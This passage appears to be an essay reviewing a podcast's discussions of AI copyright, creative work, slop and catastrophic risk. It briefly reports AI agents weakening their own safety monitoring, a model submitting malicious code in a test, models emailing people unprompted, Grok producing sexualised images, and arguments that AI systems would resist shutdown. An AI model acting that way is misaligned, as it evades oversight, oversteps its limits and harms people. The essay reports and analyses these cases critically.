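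The New York Times case has moved more slowly. Judge Sidney Stein let its main copyright claims go ahead in the spring of 2025. In January 2026, two years after the paper sued, the parties were still arguing over evidence, and Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. He had not yet ruled on fair use. The Times had meanwhile licensed its journalism to Amazon for use in AI, so Rudolph was right to expect demands for payment. She doubted the idea of a deal, but it was reasonable too, though the Times made its deal with Amazon rather than OpenAI.

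Shvartsman's forecast was about half right. The first rulings mostly allowed training, as he expected, and he foresaw the disagreement between countries. But one lawsuit went further than he predicted, ending in a $1.5 billion settlement, and Chhabria's opinion gives authors a way to win cases over training itself.

### Human-made stories

Shvartsman trusted public opinion more than the courts. His anthology, *The Digital Aesthete*, collects stories about AI and art, and people wrote all of it except one short passage. A Russian artist and writer drew the cover. Shvartsman told Byford that artists had once imagined robots sweeping the floors while people painted and wrote, but robots had taken up painting and left the sweeping to people.

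The exception is in a story by Ken Liu whose plot called for text produced by a language model, so Liu used a couple of hundred words of actual model output. Byford and Shvartsman discussed how Liu refused payment for those words and insisted on a note saying that he claimed no copyright in them. Shvartsman saw this as a deliberate artistic choice, unlike secretly using a chatbot to save work. Byford had come across the note as a reader and liked how it added to the story.

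Liu's note was also legally sound. Since March 2023 the US Copyright Office has told applicants to exclude any substantial AI-generated material from their claims, and in 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that an author must be human. Competitors may therefore be free to copy a publisher's cover if it is wholly AI-generated.

Publishers also risked angering readers by using such covers. Shvartsman said a few very big publishers had been caught using generated or heavily altered art and had replaced it after readers objected, even though they might not have broken any law. He estimated that a generated cover saved about $500, which he thought was too little to justify the anger. Byford wondered whether the bad publicity had hurt sales at all, and Shvartsman conceded that it might not have.

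Readers don't always win these disputes. In December 2022 the publisher Tor learned that a stock image on the cover of Christopher Paolini's *Fractal Noise* might be AI-generated. It kept the cover, citing its production schedule. Pressure from readers also depends on their being able to tell that an image is AI-generated, which gets harder as the images improve.

### "No creative element"

Shvartsman believed he could tell AI work from human work, at least with text. He called a language model a souped-up database that takes in data and produces a paste of it, with "no creative element". He said he quickly recognised chatbot writing when someone submitted it to one of his anthologies. He doubted that more data or computing power would change this.

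The database comparison is wrong about how LLMs work, because they predict text rather than retrieve stored records. They can memorise passages, as the Munich case showed, but they can also write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. When an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in mathematics, it did more than blend existing answers.

Mathematics has a test for success that fiction lacks, so this doesn't settle whether a model can write a good story. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested something closer to Shvartsman's claim. They asked models and trained writers to imitate well-known authors in short passages, then had readers choose between the passages without knowing which a model had written. Readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked only from instructions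 and examples, but such readers preferred the model's passages when the researchers had trained it further on an author's complete works.

Shvartsman was therefore probably right about the submissions he was getting in 2024, but wrong to think that the weakness was inherent to the models. The passages were only a few hundred words long, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can sustain this quality over a whole novel. But it strengthens the authors' case in court, because training on their books made the model a better substitute for them.

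He didn't object to machine authorship in principle. He said that if a "true AI" with original thoughts ever wrote better stories than he did, he wouldn't blame readers for buying them. He thought that was far off, and that some people would still prefer a favourite human author because taste is subjective.

### Who loses work

Shvartsman expected art to survive AI as it had survived the camera. He said most painters had made their living from portraits until photography took that work away. He admitted that there would be pain and that many people would have to retrain. The comparison is less reassuring for artists who lose work than for art as a whole. It also leaves out the dispute over training AI on artists' work, since a camera doesn't need existing paintings to function.

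He said writers of technical manuals and translators of technical texts were "in trouble" because models had been trained on so many similar documents, though someone would still have to remove the falsehoods that models stated confidently. He thought translators of fiction were not in trouble at all, because models were terrible at subtext, and he felt he had a lot of job security.

The first prediction fits the evidence better than the second. In a survey published that same month by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In November 2024 the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning said it would try AI translation on a few commercial novels, and a year later Amazon began offering machine translation to authors who publish their own e-books. Shvartsman may still be right about subtext, but a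 publisher can decide that a cheaper translation is good enough for a thriller and pay a translator less to correct it.

Sarah Brin was more interested in what artists could do with the technology. She had worked with museums on video games and digital art, and at the time of the interview she worked for a company that makes AI for games. In *Art and AI collaboration with Sarah Brin* (Byford and Brin, 2023), Byford asked her to imagine a gallery showing a huge, impressive print someone made with a single prompt. Brin said people were free to like it, but whether a museum should treat it as important was a separate question, because curators and critics also consider how a work came about, and "a computer made this" is not a very interesting story.

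She wanted curators to show the process. At a workshop in San Francisco run by the software company Autodesk, she had displayed sculptures inside the machines that cut them. She admired an artist who trains robot arms on her own gestures and then paints alongside them, and a game in which players try to stop an AI from recognising them as human. In both, a person and a system respond to each other. These examples partly answer Shvartsman, whose "paste" describes a picture that someone generates and leaves alone, not work in which an artist keeps making choices.

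Brin didn't think good art would protect artists' incomes. Like Shvartsman, she mentioned photography, which had pushed painters towards abstraction, but she said AI was affecting nearly every field at once. A displaced illustrator may find that the next trade they try is changing too. She also warned that training on existing work would produce "more of the same" in new combinations.

Brin's answer was unions, and she pointed to the Hollywood writers and actors, who were on strike when she and Byford spoke in September 2023. About two weeks later the writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI, and from treating generated text as a writer's work to cut pay and credit. The contract didn't resolve the dispute over training. Brin acknowledged that organising is much harder for freelancers, and many illustrators and translators are freelance.

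### AI slop

Gambelin welcomed image generators partly because they let people without years of practice make a picture close to the one in their heads. Her firm published a lot about ethics and was tired of stock photographs of a robot touching a human hand, so it was considering generated images, probably with the prompts listed beside them. Byford replied that the underlying problem sounded like the grind of constantly having to produce content.

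Three years later, Byford and Moretti discussed the resulting AI slop in *2025 wrap up with Lisa Talia Moretti & Ben Byford* (Byford and Moretti, 2026). Moretti traced slop at work to employers who order staff to use the tools without training them. For slop on social media, she blamed technology companies and their talk of "democratising creativity". She did not object to people experimenting, but said that not everything they made had to go on the internet.

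Byford thought the word "slop" had only entered common speech in 2025, but it was in use earlier. In *The Changelog*, the programmer Simon Willison links to his post of 8 May 2024, headed "Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content". Byford was puzzled that some slop, such as the "Italian brain rot" videos, had become popular because it was bad. He also repeated his worry about generated material getting into training data, which Gambelin had raised about images in early 2023.

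He called 2025 the year of "the end of social media", because only slop and adverts would be left. Moretti rather hoped he was right. She said the platforms had once helped communities and charities reach people, but important messages now struggled to get through. The forecast was wrong about use, or at least very early, since Meta still reported about 3.5 billion daily users across its apps in late 2025. For 2026, Byford suggested reading books.

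## How did the podcast treat catastrophic and existential risk?

The show's fullest discussion of existential risk is in its review of 2023, which Byford and Rudolph recorded on 29 December that year. Rudolph said she didn't see "evil forces" or Terminators in AI. She also disagreed with people who treated extinction as a forbidden topic, and said she made a point of reading people she thought were wrong.

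### The letter, the resignation and the summit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Elon Musk. The letter asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and also about propaganda and lost jobs. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

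Rudolph thought the letter's main value was publicity. Academics had discussed these risks among themselves for years, and by the summer "everyone was on BBC news", which put pressure on governments to regulate.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. He wrote on Twitter that day that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He no longer believed, as he once had, that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away. Later that month he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rudolph called resignations of this kind a good sign. She was warier of people who leave a company and set up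 a think tank, because some think tanks turn into lobby groups.

The British government then held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Byford couldn't get in and was frustrated that it was held behind closed doors. Rudolph disagreed with cynics who called the event a performance, and she was glad that China took part. She had the impression that the delegates had not discussed existential risk. She said they had talked about what could go wrong in the longer term and had spent a fair amount of time on bias and discrimination.

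The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union, mostly supports her account. It doesn't contain the words "existential" or "extinction", and it lists fairness, privacy and bias among the problems to address. But it warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of systems that escape human control. The meeting went further than the text, with a round table on losing control of advanced AI. In a paper published beforehand, the government said there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems.

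Rudolph also recalled much talk of a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to halt dangerous work. The declaration did not create one. Its signatories agreed to share research and meet again, but none of it was binding. She called voluntary promises from companies "complete nonsense" unless they led to regulation.

### Extinction and catastrophe

Rudolph distinguished existential risk from catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive. She thought people should be free to study extinction, but that it shouldn't be the main priority or shape public policy. She said governments should act now on catastrophic risk. Her examples were an AI system that runs the energy supply and behaves in unanticipated ways, and a cyberattack that brings down the banks and wipes out customers' money, with no authority able to restore it. She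 put such events 20 to 50 years away.

The distinction is clear as a definition but less useful as a guide to policy, because the two kinds of risk share causes. An AI system that shuts down a power grid and can't be stopped is a small version of what people who fear extinction describe, and a government would prepare for both by testing models, limiting their access to critical systems and requiring companies to report accidents. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, shows the overlap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen. Legislators have in effect taken Rudolph's advice, and the law also covers much of what the other side wanted.

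The distinction still matters when a policy requires large sacrifices. Some people would halt AI development for years to prevent extinction, but not to prevent a bank failure. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for treating extinction as a special case. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only killing everyone prevents all future generations from existing.

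But the case for giving extinction priority can be made without counting those future generations. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Rudolph said that extinction shouldn't come first, but that conclusion depends on how unlikely she thought it was, which she didn't say.

One objection is that nobody has measured the 1%. If the chance is one in a million instead, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, fewer than die on the world's roads in three days. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, found the older arguments for a high figure weak. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought they relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, and often assumed that a single system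 would suddenly become far more capable. They also assumed that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn, although developers were already training systems to do things that nobody could write down as rules.

Garfinkel made these points before ChatGPT, and the last has held up well, since current models are good at working out what people mean. But uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe isn't a reason to treat it as tiny. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds and became worried after seeing how quickly the systems were improving, without needing the old thought experiments.

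### TESCREAL and longtermism

Rudolph also brought up a critique of people who worry about extinction, though she could remember only part of its acronym, TESCREAL. Byford connected it with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team. Gebru coined the acronym with the philosopher Émile Torres, and they published their full argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), four months after the episode.

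The letters stand for seven movements. Transhumanism aims to improve human bodies and minds through technology, and extropianism was an especially optimistic 1990s version of it. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world abruptly, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermism grew out of their movement.

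Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, funders and roots in eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They thought the movements had made AGI a goal that few people in the field question, by promising utopia if it goes well and warning of extinction if it goes badly. They also argued that engineers can test whether a bridge or a medical scanner does its defined job safely, but nobody can run such a test on a system that is supposed to do everything. They wanted researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

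James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already replied to earlier versions of the argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They compared the idea to a conspiracy theory and said that it ignored transhumanism's left-wing tradition. The bundle also groups people who want to ban AGI with people racing to build it. If some of the first people to worry about extinction held ugly views, that is a reason to check their reasoning, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligent system. The engineering argument is much better, and it is also an argument about safety. Someone who accepts it has a reason to support the pause the Future of Life Institute asked for.

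Rudolph described longtermism loosely, calling it "almost a religious" outlook concerned with humanity 5,000 years from now, which she said was impossible to predict. She also conflated it with the hope of leaving our mortal bodies behind. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues for it, without relying on cyborgs or a singularity, from three claims: future people matter morally, there could be an enormous number of them, and what we do now can affect how their lives go.

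It also doesn't require a forecast for the year 7000. If humanity dies out this century, nobody will be alive then, whatever else happens. Her objection is stronger against the third claim, because it is hard to know whether a particular grant or law makes extinction less likely.

She also worried that effective altruism ranks people, so that a billionaire might count for more than she or Byford did. MacAskill's first claim is at odds with such a ranking, since it gives people equal weight whenever they live. But in a 2013 dissertation that influenced the movement, Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries have more influence on the future. Defenders answer that this concerns a life's side effects and not its worth, and that effective altruists have given large sums to fight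 malaria in poor countries. Both points are true, though the first may not reassure people whose lives would be given lower priority.

Rudolph mentioned effective altruism again when she and Byford discussed Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board had dismissed as chief executive and then reinstated that November. She had heard that people worried about existential risk thought him reckless, but stressed that this was speculation. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that he had withheld information from the board, which had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

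The religious comparison returned in October 2026. Byford's notes for "AI Delusion", his interview with David Gerard, list "the cult of AI and effective altruism" and "AI doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Gerard writes *Pivot to AI*, a newsletter hostile to the AI industry, and Stilgherrian's *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* introduces him as waiting patiently for the bubble to burst. The notes don't include what he told Byford about doomers.

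### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

The letter had set off a public argument between the two fields. Its first footnote cited a paper Gebru had co-written on the dangers of language models. She and her co-authors responded that the letter focused on imaginary future minds when companies were already exploiting workers and spreading biased systems.

Byford and Rudolph returned to this argument in their review of 2024. Rudolph said one camp told people they couldn't talk about existential risk, while the other dismissed everything happening now. She attributed the conflict partly to limited funding and partly to a contest over who controls the public conversation, in which each side thinks itself morally superior. Byford found the hostility "weird". He thought the two groups were mostly working on different problems, with little in common except the technology, and said he cared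 about both sets of problems.

He sounded less relaxed the following September. In *Fostering morality with Dr Oliver Bridge* (Byford and Bridge, 2025), he called it a personal "bug bear" that researchers had worked on robot and computer ethics for about 20 years before alignment took "all the oxygen in the room". The two remarks are compatible, since someone can care about both subjects and still think one gets too much attention.

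Survey evidence suggests that he needn't worry much about the public being distracted. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments couldn't show whether talk of existential risk diverts grants or ministers' time from those harms. Both are limited, and Rudolph's point about funding still applies to them.

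The boundary between the fields is also partly habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats privacy, bias, employment and superintelligence as parts of one subject.

### Agents with conflicting goals

In the same review, Rudolph raised a risk that belongs to both fields. She said that people had mostly dealt with chatbots one to one until then, but AI agents would deal with other agents, perhaps millions of them, and she wondered how anyone would keep control. If two people each send an agent to book the last room in a hotel, one of them won't get it. She took a more serious case from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, in which every patient's agent insists that its patient is an emergency and needs an appointment tomorrow, but the hospital doesn't have enough appointments.

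Byford compared this to the paperclip thought experiment, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else in the world. He thought agents might need some understanding of when not to push, and wondered whether companies or legislators would decide that. Rudolph expected people with money to pay for pushier agents. The sickest patient might then wait longest even if every agent served its owner perfectly.

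In the incidents that came to light in 2026, agents overstepped limits instead of competing for the same thing. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety checks. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

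That last detail makes Garfinkel's point about preferences less reassuring, because a model can learn what people want and still do something else.

Byford had come closer to these cases in *Effects of AI with Dietmar Fischer* (Byford and Fischer, 2026), which he recorded in February 2026. He said that people had given models access to email and that the models had then emailed people unprompted. He thought AI could "quite easily" hurt us simply because we had given it too much access.

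### Grok and harm in the present

While ethicists and safety researchers argued about priorities, a chatbot from Musk's xAI was already causing harm. Around New Year 2026, users of his social network X found that the chatbot, Grok, would turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

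Byford and Moretti discussed the scandal on 9 January, while it was still going on. Byford said it is hard to add limits to a large image model afterwards, because to the system an acceptable picture and an illegal one are both just pictures. Moretti called the feature a design decision and couldn't understand how anyone had approved it. She thought existing laws were adequate and the failure was in enforcement. Italy had blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over data protection, so she asked why governments didn't simply switch X off. Byford suggested banning Grok but not the rest of X.

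Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. X then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, which suggests Moretti was right about the design decision. Byford also had a point, since Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce some sexualised images in early February.

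Rudolph's distinction between extinction and catastrophe does not cover a case like this. No single image was a catastrophe, but the total harm was very large, and it required neither superintelligence nor a failed power grid. The case also falls under both AI ethics, as an abuse of women and children, and AI safety, as a company's failure to control what its model did.

### Whether a machine has to want anything

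In the February conversation, Byford told Fischer that a chatbot has "no skin in the game" and "doesn't want for anything". He was advising people who treat chatbots as friends, but listeners could also take the remark as a reason not to fear AI. Robert Miles had answered that argument on the show in 2021, saying that a chess program pursues checkmate without wanting to survive.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the argument in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives". He argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal without resources or while it is off. The notes for *Intelligence explosion with James Barrat* (Byford and Barrat, 2026) include basic drives among their topics, along with the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to design a better AI would start a rapid chain of improvements.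 Barrat has written two books warning about superintelligence, but the notes don't record his arguments.

Fischer, an economist turned marketer, thought on bad days that humans might be obsolete in three to five years, or even extinct. On good days he hoped to stay healthy long enough for AI to let him live forever. He borrowed an example from a novelist he was about to interview, in which tiny self-copying machines sent to mine the moon go wrong and destroy it, even though they aren't intelligent and don't want anything.

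Byford said that people had expected AI to be like Spock, the logical officer in *Star Trek*, and had got the impulsive Captain Kirk. Fischer joked that a Spock who decided to kill humanity would be good at it, while a Kirk would make mistakes and leave people a chance. Such mistakes are a real source of safety, but one that shrinks as models improve, and some models can already reason well enough to prove theorems.

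In *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024), Wallach, who co-wrote one of the first books on teaching machines ethics, said he was less concerned about superintelligence than about people overestimating how intelligent systems are and therefore putting them in charge of critical decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, but his concern still applies, because a system can excel at mathematics and still judge badly who should get a hospital bed. He also said that computer scientists at workshops he organised had been "amazingly cavalier" about ethics, and had used the term "value alignment" as if it settled which values to align systems with.

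### Good character or better training

Bridge, who teaches the psychology of education at Exeter, thought there was "a very good chance" that people would be unable to control powerful machines, so he concluded that we will need their sense of morality to overlap with ours. Developers usually write a rule or a reward and try to make it moral, but he favours virtue ethics, which asks what a good character is like instead of which acts are right. A person with a good character does the right thing without consulting a rule. Bridge admitted that this approach is difficult to apply to machines, because moral behaviour in people depends on emotion, which machines don't have as we understand it. He also couldn't say how his knowledge of children would carry over.

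Rebecca Raper, a robotics lecturer at Cranfield University, distrusted attempts to give machines human values, because someone has to choose whose values to use. In *Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper* (Byford and Raper, 2026), Byford said that the language models people chat with are "more or less not safe", and Raper agreed that safety was pressing. She compared the guardrails that developers add after training to a police force that has to grow as the models become more powerful. She wanted people to govern how a model makes decisions from the first stage of training, and gave film age ratings as an example of simple governance.

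Byford doubted that this could work for a general system. A website that recommends children's films has a known audience, but anyone can ask a chatbot anything, and a researcher may have a good reason to ask about something dangerous.

Some of what Raper wants is possible. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material about biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models did much worse on questions about the subject and were hard to retrain on it, but did about as well as before on other tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Raper's method also still requires choosing values, because somebody has to decide what to remove, just as somebody decides which films a 12-year-old may see.

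### Who will put the brakes on

Despite his doubts about control, Bridge told Byford that he wasn't scared. He expected people to "hit on the brakes" before things got rough, and called this "just faith in humanity". That faith is hard to reconcile with his doubts, because if the machines may be beyond our control, people may be unable to stop them by the time most want to.

Wallach was less optimistic. He thought a few companies with obligations to their shareholders were steering the technology, and he doubted governments would control it before "some relatively major tragedy". He hoped for what he called a salt march moment, after Gandhi's protest against the British salt tax, in which a small act changes a society's direction.

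Fischer and Byford called the tragedy a "Fukushima moment", after the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan. Fischer thought the world might not need one, since Australia had already banned young teenagers from social media. Byford pointed out that governments had done too little about the suicides and the Grok images that had already occurred, and reasoned that it would take something worse to make them act.
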